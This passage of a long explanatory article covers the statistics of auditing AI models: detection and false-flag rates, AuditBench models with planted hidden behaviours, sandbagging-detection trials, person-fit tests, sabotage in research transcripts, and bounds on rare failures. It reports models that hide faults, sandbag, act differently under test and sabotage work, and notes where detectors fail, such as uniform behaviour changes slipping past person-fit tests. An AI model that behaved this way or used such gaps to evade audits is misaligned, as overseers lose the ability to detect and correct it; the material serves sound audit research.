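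The deep test in a layered audit consists of a tool and whoever uses it, so its detection rate has to come from a trial of both together. In Treutlein and colleagues' trial, the agent's summary identified one saboteur, while Bowman identified all three from the same transcripts. A company that replaces its expert readers with an agent, or one agent with another, can't assume that the old detection rate still holds.

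### The same tools on differently planted faults

Sheshadri and colleagues planted half of their faults by training models on documents that described the behaviour, and half by training them on example conversations that showed it. The training method affected the results more than most of the tools did. Automated text completion, the best tool overall, succeeded in about 85% of runs on the models trained with documents. Its average over all 56 models was 58.0%, so its success rate on those trained with conversations must have been about 31%. The same tool could therefore look excellent or mediocre depending on which models a trial included.

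This is probably because a model trained on documents about its own fault has learned to write such documents, and a tool that has the model continue raw text is well suited to eliciting them. A model that learned its fault from examples has less of this kind of text to reproduce.

On average, five tools that read the model's internals raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points on models that the researchers had trained more strongly not to confess. On the hardest group, 9 of the 12 extra tools did worse than chat alone, and the best did only 2.1 points better.

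Wang and colleagues gave the agent that audited their medical models both black-box and white-box tools, because an auditor who can read a model's internals can almost certainly question it too. Testing an internal tool by itself therefore measures its performance under conditions that few auditors will face.

### Trials with no sound models

All 56 *AuditBench* models carry a planted behaviour, so nobody can calculate a predictive value from the trial. The agent must also guess in every case, so it cannot answer that nothing is wrong.

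The missing false-flag rate matters a great deal to the company with 1,000 fine-tuned versions. At a success rate of 58%, the best set of tools would identify the faults in 29 of its 50 faulty versions. If the agent also convincingly accused 5% of the 950 sound ones, about 38% of its accusations would be correct. If it accused half of them, fewer than 6% would be correct. The *AuditBench* results are compatible with either false-flag rate. Egler and colleagues could state a false-flag rate because they also audited sound models.

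A trial without sound models also favours tools that encourage accusations. An agent that reports every oddity will sometimes name the planted one, and it isn't penalised for its other reports. For example, the models that researchers tried to make more honest confessed to things they hadn't done. In *AuditBench* these false confessions happened to lower the success rate, but with another set of behaviours, some of them might have matched the right answer.

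In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) ran the missing control for a different auditing method. They trained a second copy of the underlying model, the student, to imitate a suspect *AuditBench* model's answers to ordinary questions. The student tends to pick up the hidden behaviour faster than the reluctance to talk about it, so an auditor can question the student instead. In their blind test, the auditor was an AI model whose training data predated *AuditBench*. It read three randomly chosen answers, without a list of possible behaviours, and could conclude that there was no hidden behaviour. It got at least the topic right for 78% of the sets of three answers from the students and 38% of those from the original models.

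These rates come from the most direct of three sets of instructions. Identifying the topic of a behaviour is also easier than describing the behaviour. The test covered only 14 models, each with a behaviour planted using documents and each trained against confession by the weaker of two methods. The auditing method helped less when the student was a much smaller model or when the audited model had gone through the stronger training against confession.

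To check for false confessions, Prasanna and colleagues repeated the procedure with a suspect that had no planted behaviour and scored the student's answers against all 14 behaviours. For 12 of them, the student appeared to confess in at most 1.5% of answers. For the other two, trying to form an emotional bond with the user and promoting itself, the rate reached 16.5%. The questions caused most of these apparent confessions. When pressed to name a goal, the model often made one up about keeping users engaged or promoting its developer, and it had already done so in 9% and 6.5% of answers before the imitation training.

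The students with planted faults confessed in 97% to 100% of answers for those two behaviours, so a high threshold would still separate them from the sound student. But an auditor who treated any single confession as proof would often find fault with a sound model. At a false-confession rate of 16.5% per answer, three independent answers have a 42% chance of including at least one false confession.

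### Models that behave differently under test

Some trials examine whether a model's test results reflect its normal behavior. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* reports one from December 2025. A red team trained five models, some of which did worse than they could on certain tests. The rest were decoys that did not underperform. Either kind could have harmless oddities that might mislead a detector. A blue team tried ten methods to identify which models were underperforming, and on which tests.

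Black-box methods mostly failed. Neither software nor people found reliable signs in the transcripts, and prompts designed to draw out an admission did not distinguish the faulty models from the decoys. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, did better at first. In a later stage, oddities introduced by the red team caused the probes to give false positives, and the blue team lost confidence in them.

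The blue team then fine-tuned the models on correct solutions, expecting models that had held back to improve more than those that had not. Training on a single example from the test itself restored full performance in every case. But the decoys improved as well, so improvement did not reveal which models had been underperforming. Training on a related test exposed only some of the underperforming models.

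The AI Security Institute therefore distinguishes removing sandbagging from detecting it. An auditor who only needs to know how capable the models are can give them all the same extra training and measure the result, without working out which ones had held back. The Institute still wants to detect sandbagging, because a model that does it may be deceptive in other ways. The training also requires access that outside auditors often don't have, and tasks for which someone can write a correct solution. The trial used five models and an artificial form of underperformance, so it can't provide a detection rate for real sandbagging. The Institute thinks a truly deceptive model might be easier to catch, because it would have to reason about when to hold back.

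Black-box tests did much better in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* by Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), though on an easier problem. Item response theory is the statistics behind many school and aptitude tests. The researchers applied it to the answers of up to 192 language models to eight sets of safety questions. The chance that a model answers a question safely is

P(safe answer) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

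Here θ is the model's general tendency to answer safely, *b* is the difficulty of the question, and *a* measures how sharply the question separates safer models from less safe ones. The curve has the same S-shape as an engineer's probability-of-detection curve, with θ in place of the logarithm of crack size.

The fitted curves can also be used to check whether one model's answers are consistent with each other. Suppose a model's θ implies that it refuses an obviously harmful request 95% of the time and a borderline one 20% of the time. It then has a 76% chance of refusing the first and answering the second, and a 1% chance of doing the reverse. A *person-fit* statistic combines such probabilities over all the questions and compares the total with what a typical model at that θ would get. A very low value means that the pattern of answers is unusual, even if the overall score is normal.

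Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this on 196 harmful requests. They told models in the prompt that they were under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible. The paper calls this sandbagging, although these models looked safer than usual rather than less capable. In some runs the instruction covered every question, and in others it covered only the model's weakest category of harm or questions containing a particular phrase. The researchers tried three wordings of the instruction. They set the threshold so that the test flagged 10% of 171 unaltered models.

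| Where the model changed its behaviour | Plain wording | Persona | Incentive | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only in its weakest category | 10 of 11 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 90% |
| Only where a phrase appeared | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 97% |
| On every question | 2 of 11 | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 35% |

The test misses most models that changed on every question because their answers are still consistent with each other. A model that is more cautious everywhere looks like a naturally cautious one. With 100 questions instead of 196, the plain wording gave almost the same results, detecting 11 of 11 models that changed in the weakest category and 1 of 11 that changed on every question. The test would therefore work as a short screen.

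The person-fit test has the same false-flag rate as the screen in the 1,000-model example. If all 50 faulty versions had changed only in their weakest category, the test would catch about 45 of them at the plain-wording rate. If all had changed on every question, it would catch about 9. There would be 95 false flags in both cases, so predictive value would be about 32% in the first and 9% in the second. The test's detection rate is therefore meaningless unless the kind of fault is also given.

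The second test compares a model's θ, measured on 40 questions, with an earlier measurement. When the model changed on every question, θ moved by a median of 1.69, enough to multiply the odds of a safe answer by about five on a question with *a* = 1. The other two kinds of change moved θ by only 0.24 to 0.35. The second test caught 84% of the runs that person-fit was worst at detecting, and the two tests together flagged 94% to 97% of runs of each kind.

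Combining the tests this way is a parallel design, so their false flags add up too. If the second test also flagged 10% of unaltered models, independently of the first, the pair would flag 19%. The second test also needs a measurement taken earlier, when the model was behaving normally, which an outside auditor may not have. The first test's 10% rate holds by construction because the researchers set the threshold on the same 171 models, so a new family of models with unusual but honest habits could trigger more false flags.

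The models in this trial were following a prompt, and the researchers warn that they may be easier to catch than models trained to behave this way. This probably explains much of the contrast with the AI Security Institute's trial, in which a red team had trained the models and black-box methods found little.

### Auditing a piece of work

Auditors may also need to judge work that an AI system or a researcher has produced, without testing the model itself. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) reports such a trial. A neutral team chose 10 new research questions from proposals by staff at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The team also wrote a short motivation for each project, set minimum and maximum spending on computing, and ruled on disputes. One red-team researcher then carried out the projects from start to finish, with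 honest and sabotaged runs. The auditors received the record of a single run and did not know whether it was honest or sabotaged.

The auditors struggled, as the title indicates. Their task was probably harder than Bowman's. He had many transcripts from each model and needed only a few clear acts of sabotage. These auditors had one record, and a bad choice in an experiment can easily be an honest mistake. The trial includes honest runs, so it can measure false flags as well as detections, and the projects were new, so the auditors had no published result to compare them with. But one person did all the sabotage, and auditors might do better or worse against someone with different habits.

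## How many tests one system needs, and what a clean result shows

Some faulty models misbehave only occasionally. A model that sabotages one coding task in 1,000 will pass most short tests, so an auditor needs to know how many tests would probably expose it and what it means if none do.

### The chance of seeing a rare behaviour

Suppose a model misbehaves in a share *p* of tests, and the grader (the person or AI model that judges the transcripts) recognises a share *g* of the cases. Each test then produces a recognised case with probability *gp*. If the tests are independent, all *m* of them come up empty with probability (1 − *gp*)ᵐ, so

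P(at least one finding) = 1 − (1 − *gp*)ᵐ

The trial of Anthropic's pre-release audit produced about 2,100 transcripts. With a perfect grader, 2,100 tests have an 88% chance of catching a behaviour that appears in 0.1% of tests on average, but only a 19% chance if it appears in 0.01%. A grader that recognises 80% of cases lowers the first figure to 81%, the same as running 420 fewer tests. If the grader can't recognise a certain kind of misbehaviour at all, more tests won't help catch it.

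| Number of tests | Chance of a finding at a rate of 1% | At 0.1% | At 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 313 | 96% | 27% | 3% |
| 520 | 99% | 41% | 5% |
| 2,100 | over 99% | 88% | 19% |
| 30,000 | over 99% | over 99% | 95% |

The first two rows are the sizes of StrongREJECT and AdvBench, two public sets of harmful requests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) uses the term "false certification" for a clean result from a model that does misbehave. If a model misbehaves on 0.1% of prompts, the chance of a false certification is 73% with StrongREJECT, and it takes about 3,000 prompts to bring that chance below 5%. The largest public set in the paper's review has 2,100 prompts.

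Each row of the table is a probability-of-detection curve, with the behaviour's frequency replacing crack length. If each of the 50 faulty versions in the 1,000-model example misbehaved in 1% of its answers, a screen with a perfect grader would need about 160 questions per version to catch 80% of them. If each misbehaved in 0.1% of its answers, the screen would need about 1,600.

### The rule of three

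If all *m* tests are clean, the auditor can't conclude that the rate is zero, but can rule out rates high enough that at least one test would probably have caught the behaviour. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ᵐ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *m* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*m*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 2,100 clean tests the bound is 0.14%, or about one in 700. The 29-crack test uses the same calculation.

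With an imperfect grader the bound becomes 3/(*gm*), or 0.18% if the grader recognises 80% of cases. If one of the 2,100 tests finds something, the bound for a perfect grader rises to about 4.7/*m*, or 0.23%. Some papers report a two-sided 95% interval, which gives about 3.7/*m* for a clean result, so the bounds from two audits can differ even when the data are the same.

People can easily read too much into a bound like this. A model that misbehaved in 0.14% of conversations would do so 1,400 times a day if it had a million conversations a day. A clean result also does little to distinguish a sound model from one that misbehaves in one test out of 10,000 on average, because the second model would pass all 2,100 tests 81% of the time. An auditor who initially thought the two equally likely should put the chance that the model is sound at only 55% after the clean result.

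### When the tests resemble each other

The formulas above assume that the tests are independent, but auditors often run several on the same instruction. Anthropic's 2,100 transcripts came from about 700 seeds, or three per seed. If a seed that provokes misbehaviour once tends to provoke it again, the second and third transcripts add less than the first. The formula from survey sampling that applied to panels of auditors also works here, with *k* transcripts per seed and a correlation of *r* between their results:

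effective number = *m* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

At *r* = 0.5, the 2,100 transcripts count as about 1,050 independent ones. The upper bound on the behaviour's rate after a clean result doubles to 0.29%, and the chance of catching a behaviour with a rate of 0.1% falls from 88% to 65%. If each set of three transcripts always agreed, the 2,100 would count as 700.

For rare behaviour, 1,050 is a cautious figure. The 2,100 transcripts are equivalent to 1,050 independent tests if every seed that provokes misbehaviour does so in exactly two of its three transcripts. If some seeds provoke it in one transcript and others in all three, the transcripts are equivalent to up to 1,400 independent tests at the same correlation.

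Repeated runs of one prompt usually agree. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B on each prompt with 20 combinations of random seed and temperature, a setting that controls how varied the answers are. A single run matched the majority verdict 92.5% of the time. That result concerns ordinary refusals, and repetition can matter much more for rare failures. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) sent the same model the 313 StrongREJECT requests. The model's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 random answers to each request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them.

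Rewording a prompt can change the rate even more. The model Phi-4 had an estimated probability of about one in a million of giving a harmful answer to one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but a rewording with the same meaning raised it to 19%. Thousands of clean answers to a single wording are therefore weak evidence of how the model would answer other wordings, and an auditor with a fixed budget will usually learn more from new wordings than from repeats.

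Auditors also have to choose which unit to count. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports a control group in which none of 20 components gave a false signal, so the upper bound on the false-signal rate is 13.9%. Splitting the same data into 54 smaller units also gives no false signals, but lowers the bound to 5.4%. The paper bases its claim on the 20 components, which is safer because units from the same component may not be independent.

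AI developers also count tests in different ways. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares published figures from several of them. One from OpenAI counts repeated attempts at a single task, while one from Anthropic counts tasks, each of which the model attempted up to 30 times. A "0%" reported without the number of tests is even harder to interpret, since it could mean 0 of 20 or, after rounding, 4 of 1,000.

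### Which prompts the bound covers

The rule of three gives an upper bound on how often a model misbehaves on prompts like those in the test. If the prompts come from seeds written to provoke sabotage, the bound applies to that kind of prompt. The rate of misbehavior in ordinary use could be much lower, because few users create such situations. It could also be higher for a fault that the seeds don't test for, such as flattery.

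The most direct solution is to test on prompts from real use. OpenAI takes conversations that users had with an existing model, removes the last answer and has the new model write a replacement. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) used this method to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would show 20 kinds of misbehaviour, then compared the forecasts with the rates after release.

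They also tried to forecast rates from prompts that had provoked misbehaviour before. When the rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the replayed conversations predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases and the provocative prompts in 7 of 13. But replaying conversations was not clearly better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the previous model. It was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score across all 20 was no better.

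Even prompts from real use don't guarantee a correct bound. The method's worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator and presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the rate after release was 35.2, 21 times as high. At the predicted rate, a test of 100,000 answers would have had an 18% chance of finding no cases. The rule of three would then have given an upper bound of 3 per 100,000, less than a tenth of the rate after release.

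Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test environment and the real product, such as tools that respond differently. Differences in the prompts mattered less. Their method also makes tests harder for the model to recognise. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, close to the 5.4% of real conversations it labelled as tests, but it correctly identified almost all of the traditional tests.

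OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the method can detect only behaviours that occur at least about once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a million of them.

Auditors who want to catch rarer failures have to search for them by choosing prompts they expect to cause trouble. An investigator agent picks each question based on the last answer, so its 2,100 questions are not a random sample, and 3/2,100 does not bound the failure rate in ordinary use. A clean result shows only that this agent found nothing with this budget. A finding is also hard to interpret. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a search can turn up failures too rare ever to occur in practice, and can miss common ones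 by looking in the wrong place.

If an auditor knows how common the chosen prompts are in ordinary use, they can estimate how often those prompts cause misbehaviour there. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 mentions a particular company, and the auditor runs 1,000 independent tests that all mention it. If all are clean, the model misbehaves on at most 0.3% of such prompts, which is at most 3 of every 10 million ordinary prompts. Getting the same bound from ordinary prompts would take 10 million clean tests. But the bound covers only this trigger, not others the auditor didn't think of.

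### Estimating rates too low to observe

Several recent methods estimate rates that would take too many tests to observe directly. They do this by using more information from each test than just whether the model misbehaved.

Jones and colleagues use the probability that a prompt will produce the harmful behaviour, which they call its *elicitation probability*. Two prompts can both get a refusal when one has a 1 in 100 chance of a harmful answer and the other 1 in a billion. Most of the danger comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities, so the researchers measure how quickly the highest value grows as they test more prompts, and extrapolate. They convert each probability *p* to a score:

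ψ = −ln(−ln *p*)

Extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs, suggests that once ψ is high enough, the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above ψ falls in a straight line as ψ rises. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores.

Suppose the most dangerous prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. A straight-line extrapolation shrinks it by another third with every tenfold increase in prompts, so the forecast is 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or 0.2%, for the most dangerous in 10,000 and 1.7% for the most dangerous in 100,000.

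Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but some large misses raised the average error to a factor of about 50. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is.

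Most of these checks used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which researchers can compute from the model's word probabilities, but a model can give the same information in many other words. In a smaller check based on repeated answers, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the highest probability would exceed 50%. The method also assumes that the test prompts and the later ones come from the same distribution, and the researchers didn't test what happens when users change their behaviour. Their longest forecasts covered three orders of magnitude, while a popular model may answer billions of prompts.

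Angell and colleagues estimate the elicitation probability itself, using a technique called *importance sampling*. They make an unsafe copy of the model by altering its internal values so that it refuses less often, collect answers from the copy, and correct for the alteration. Each harmful answer counts in proportion to

weight = probability under the original model ÷ probability under the unsafe copy

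Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers from the copy are harmful, and the copy was 10,000 times as likely as the original to give each of them. The original's estimated rate of harmful answers is then 100 × 0.0001 ÷ 1,000, or one in 100,000. Finding one by testing the original directly would take about 100,000 tries on average.

Angell and colleagues compared their importance sampling estimates with 10,000 directly sampled answers per prompt on five small models. The two methods mostly agreed, and importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. This check can't confirm the lowest estimates. By the rule of three, 10,000 clean answers show only that the rate is below 0.03%, with 95% confidence, and the researchers left out prompts with no harmful answers in the direct sample. They report one probability of 5 in a trillion, which nobody could verify by direct sampling.

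Importance sampling also needs the model's weights and a reliable judge of harm. It can give a wrong estimate without any sign of error if the unsafe copy rarely misbehaves in the way the original does. A copy that has only lost its tendency to refuse may never sabotage code, even if the original sometimes does so covertly, and the estimate would then be close to zero whatever the true rate.

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, calculate a guaranteed lower bound on the probability that a language model gives a harmful answer. A model writes one token at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. Multiplying these gives the probability of a whole answer, so all possible answers form a tree with a known probability on each branch. The researchers search the branches that look most likely to turn harmful and add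 up the probabilities of those that do. The total can't exceed the true probability, because it includes only the harmful branches they found.

In one test, a small Llama model was asked how to make an explosive. Ordinary sampling found no harmful answers, so it could only place the probability of one between 0 and 5.2%. With the same amount of computing, the tree search proved that the probability was at least 4 in 10 million. The true probability could still be anywhere between that and 5.2%, which is more than 100,000 times higher. The tree search shows that the model can misbehave, but it doesn't provide the low upper bound an auditor needs to call a model safe.

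The proof replaces an experimental check, but it depends on the rule used to decide what is harmful. In three of their four experiments, Nazeri and colleagues counted an answer as harmful if it contained any word on a short list. The guarantee there is about those words, so an answer that used one in a warning would also count as harmful. The guarantee also holds only for a single prompt and a single set of model settings.

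An outside auditor without access to the model's internals could use the method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026). It measures a behaviour on a scale, such as the length of a runaway answer, and works up to the extreme cases in steps. It starts with 1,000 random prompts, keeps the 100 with the longest answers, and varies those to get 900 more whose answers are at least as long as the shortest of the 100. It repeats this until enough answers reach 20,000 tokens. Each step keeps a tenth of the group, so if 33% of the answers reach the target after two steps, the estimated rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.33, or 0.33%.

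With 3,700 prompts, this method estimated the rate of runaway answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 at about 0.03%. The same number of independent prompts would have produced about one such answer, too few for a useful estimate. In four set-ups where the researchers could also sample directly, the average of five runs fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling. The researchers claim accuracy only for rates in the range they checked this way.

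Their prompts are random strings of tokens chosen with the help of a second model. For one Nvidia model, changing that second model moved the estimated rate of runaway answers from 54.5% to 0.9%. Eshra and colleagues therefore present their figures as a way to compare models on the same prompts, not as rates in actual use. The method also needs milder versions of the behaviour to lead it towards the extreme ones. It would help little against a model that behaves perfectly until a particular trigger appears, because the answers to other prompts would not show which prompts were closer to the trigger.

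## Estimating the faults missed when only flagged systems are examined closely

The organisers of a trial know how many faults there are, but nobody knows this in a live audit. In a layered audit, the faults that the screen misses also go unrecorded, because the deep test runs only on what the screen flags. In the 1,000-model example, the screen flags 135 versions and clears 865. The deep test confirms 36 faults, so according to the company's records the screen caught 36 of 36 known faults, or 100%. The true rate is 80%, because the screen also cleared ten faulty versions that the records don't count as faults.

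Medical researchers call this *verification bias*. It arises when only patients who screen positive get a biopsy, so doctors rarely learn about the cancers the screen missed. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review by Reid, Lachs and Feinstein that found the bias in 54% of 112 studies from major medical journals.

### Testing a sample of the cleared systems

Begg and Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. The auditor gives the deep test to some of the cleared systems as well, then scales up the faults found in each group:

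estimated faults in a group = faults found ÷ share of the group that got the deep test

The screen's estimated detection rate is the estimate for the flagged group divided by the sum of the estimates for both groups.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example with 500 patients. A scan looks abnormal in 100 of them, and 75 of those have a biopsy, which finds 50 cancers. Of the 400 patients with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, which finds 5 cancers. Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But only three-quarters of the abnormal group and a tenth of the normal group had a biopsy, which implies about 67 cancers in the whole abnormal group and 50 in the whole normal group. The corrected detection rate is 67 out of 117, or 57%.

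Suppose the company with 1,000 versions runs the deep test on 200 randomly chosen versions from the 865 that the screen cleared, and finds 2 more faults. The estimated number of faults the screen missed is 2 × 865 ÷ 200, or 8.65. The company deep-tested every flagged version, so the 36 faults it found there need no scaling. The screen's estimated detection rate is 36 ÷ (36 + 8.65), or 81%.

That is close to the truth, but the company can't be confident in it. Finding 2 faults in 200 versions gives a rate of 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.12% to 3.6%. Applied to 865 versions, this means between 1 and 31 missed faults, and a detection rate between 54% and 97%. (The interval treats the 865 as a sample from an endless supply. The screen has certainly missed at least the 2 faults found, so the rate can't be above 95%, and an exact calculation for a group of 865 gives 56% to 95%.)

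The range is wide because the estimate depends on a few missed faults, each counted more than four times. The deep test could find about 9 of the 10 faulty versions that the screen cleared. The table shows what the company would conclude from different samples of 200 and how likely each result is.

| Faults found in the sample | Chance of this result | Estimated missed faults | Screen's estimated detection rate |
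|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 25% | 4 | 89% |
| 2 | 31% | 9 | 81% |
| 3 | 22% | 13 | 74% |
| 4 | 10% | 17 | 68% |

The estimate becomes less certain as the screen improves, because there are fewer missed faults to find. Cronin and Vickers describe a study of a test for the virus that causes cervical cancer. The researchers corrected for verification bias and reported a detection rate of 100%, but they had found no missed cases. Finding one would have lowered the estimate to 70%. A study of a heart scan found 32 missed cases and estimated a detection rate of 65%. Finding 25 or 40 instead would have changed the estimate only to 68% or 62%. In Cronin and Vickers's simulations, a screening study of 5,000 patients in which 10% had the definitive test was about as precise as a study of 100 patients who all had it.

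The deep test also falsely flags 2% of sound versions, or about 4 of the roughly 198 in the sample. Counting these as faults would give the company 6 instead of 2 and lower the screen's estimated detection rate to about 58%. The company therefore has to investigate every flag in the sample until it knows whether the fault is real, which is feasible because there are only about six.

The sample also has to be random. Begg and Greenes's correction assumes that only the screen's result affects which versions get the deep test. If the company chooses cleared versions that customers have complained about, it will probably find more faults, but it can't multiply their number by 865/200. It should still test those versions, but count them as a separate group in which every version was tested.

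### Faults that the deep test also misses

Sampling the cleared versions can reveal only faults that the deep test can find. In the 1,000-model example, the deep test finds 36 of the 40 faulty versions that the screen flagged and would find 9 of the 10 that the screen cleared. It would miss the other 5 faulty versions even if the company ran it on all 1,000.

This does not bias the estimate of the screen's detection rate if the two tests make errors independently, since 36 out of 45 is 80%, the same as 40 out of 50. But the layered audit appears to find 80% of faults (36 of 45) when it really finds 72% (36 of 50).

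If the two tests tend to miss the same faults, the screen's estimated detection rate is wrong too. At the correlation of 0.5 used earlier, the deep test confirms 39 of the 40 faulty versions that the screen flagged but would find only 6 of the 10 that it cleared. Even with the deep test run on every version, the screen's detection rate would appear to be 39 out of 45, or 87%, when it is actually 80%. Medical studies have the same weakness because they treat the definitive test as perfect or nearly so, although *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* points out that it is often just the best test available.

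Some auditors may be tempted to save money by checking the cleared systems with a cheaper method. For example, the company could give flagged versions the deep test and assume that a cleared version is sound unless a customer complains within a year. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* calls this *differential* verification bias. When positive cases get the better test and negative cases get a weaker one, the study overestimates both the detection rate and the share of sound cases that the screen clears. In a large American study of scans for blood clots in the lung, only 57 of the 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had the definitive X-ray examination. The researchers judged the other 74 by a different standard.

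### Dividing checks between flagged and cleared records

Researchers who use AI to label large collections of text have the same problem, because they usually check the labels by reading a sample of the records the AI flagged. Farahat (2026) tested this in *Who Is the Regression About?* on 35,618 LinkedIn job adverts. He had a small language model mark the adverts for remote jobs, then used the labels to estimate how much more those jobs pay. About 95% of the adverts the model flagged were remote according to their text, so the labels would have passed the usual check. But the model missed 55% of the adverts that employers had marked as remote.

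The missed jobs paid about 8% more than those the model caught in comparable groups. The model often overlooked a single mention of remote work in a long advert, and long adverts tended to be for better-paid jobs. As a result, the estimated pay gap was nearly 40% too low. The 55% depends partly on definition, since about half of the missed adverts said nothing about where the work was done, and nobody could have labelled them correctly from the text alone. An AI auditor should still expect the faults a screen misses to differ from those it catches. A sample of the cleared systems shows both what kinds of fault the screen missed and how many.

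Farahat's solution is to check both flagged and unflagged records, in two rounds. He divides the records into ten groups by how likely the model is to flag them, and splits each group into flagged and unflagged records. The first round is a pilot of 150 to 300 records, with at least two from each of these 20 sets. He allocates the second round's checks using *Neyman allocation*, which makes the number of checks in each set proportional to its size multiplied by how much the errors in it vary, so large sets and sets with many errors get more checks.

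When errors are rare, the pilot may read only a few records in a set and find no errors. The estimated variation is then zero, so the rule assigns no further checks there. Farahat therefore replaces the zero with the upper bound from the rule of three. Most of the uncertainty in his audit came from 28,500 unflagged adverts whose text contained no keyword for remote work. After the pilot, the upper bound on remote jobs among them was 3.3%, or about 940 adverts. Readers checked 336 in total and found no remote jobs, which lowered the bound to 0.9%, or about 250.

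The company could use Neyman allocation for its 200 checks of cleared versions. Suppose 165 of the 865 scored just below the screen's threshold and contain 7 of the 10 faulty versions, while the other 700 contain 3. A simple random sample would include about 38 of those 165, while Neyman allocation would include 84. If the deep test were perfect, this would reduce the typical error in the estimated number of missed faults from about 5.7 to 4.6. But the company would have to guess in advance where the faults are, so it is safer to keep some checks random. In an audit of the species labels on 33,403 wildlife camera records from Kenya, *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) assigns 70% of the checks by predicted error and spreads the other 30% at random over the remaining records.

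Farahat also hid the model's labels and the salaries from the people and the AI model that read the adverts. In an early round, one person read 200 adverts with the salaries visible. The link between pay and the jobs this person called remote was about three times as strong as when the same person read the adverts blind. With only 200 adverts, this is suggestive at most. Still, an expert who knows that the screen cleared a model may look less hard for a fault, so the company should mix cleared versions with flagged ones and not tell the expert which are which.

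### Comparing two auditors

Auditors can also estimate the number of missed faults by comparing what two auditors find independently. The method, *capture-recapture*, comes from biologists, who use it to count wild animals. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and later catch some more. If half of the second catch have marks, the first catch was probably about half of the population.

Suppose one auditor finds 18 faults in a batch of models and another finds 15, with 10 in common. The second auditor found 10 of the first one's 18 faults, or 56%. If the second auditor finds 56% of all faults, the 15 must be 56% of the total, which is therefore 27. The general formula, known as the Lincoln-Petersen estimate, is

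estimated total = (faults found by A × faults found by B) ÷ faults found by both

The two auditors have found 23 different faults out of an estimated total of 27, so an estimated 4 remain. The same estimate comes from multiplying the 8 faults that only the first auditor found by the 5 that only the second found, then dividing by the 10 that both found (8 × 5 ÷ 10 = 4).

The formula tends to be inaccurate for small samples, so many researchers use a version by Chapman, which adds 1 to each count and subtracts 1 at the end. Here it gives 19 × 16 ÷ 11 − 1, or 26.6, with a 95% interval of about 21 to 32. The lower end of that interval is impossible, because the auditors have already found 23 faults.

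The formula assumes that each auditor is equally likely to find any fault, and that one auditor finding a fault doesn't change the chance that the other finds it. If there were really 40 faults, 13 of which neither auditor could find, both would find faults only among the other 27. They could easily get the results above, and the estimate would still be 27.

The bias can be severe even when the auditors' blind spots only partly overlap. Suppose the company ran both its screen and its deep test on all 1,000 versions and removed the false flags. If the tests were independent, they would find 40 and 45 faults with 36 in common, giving the correct estimate of 40 × 45 ÷ 36 = 50. At a correlation of 0.5, they would have 39 in common, and the estimate would fall to 46.2. The tests would have found 46 different faults between them, so the company would conclude that almost none were left, although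 both tests had missed four.

In 1998, for example, Lawrence and Giles estimated the size of the web from the overlap between search engines. They noted that their estimate was a lower bound because search engines tend to find the same pages. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026) reports that a later analysis of the same data, which allowed for some pages being harder to find than others, gave a total about 2.5 times as large.

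The estimate can also be too high. If one auditor looks mainly for harmful answers and the other for hidden goals, they will find few of the same faults even if few remain undiscovered. False findings raise the estimate too, because two auditors rarely make up the same one. If 3 of the first auditor's 18 findings and 3 of the second's 15 were false, removing them would lower the estimate from 27 to 18. Someone also has to decide when two differently worded reports describe the same fault, since missed matches reduce the overlap and raise the estimate.

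### How well the comparison works

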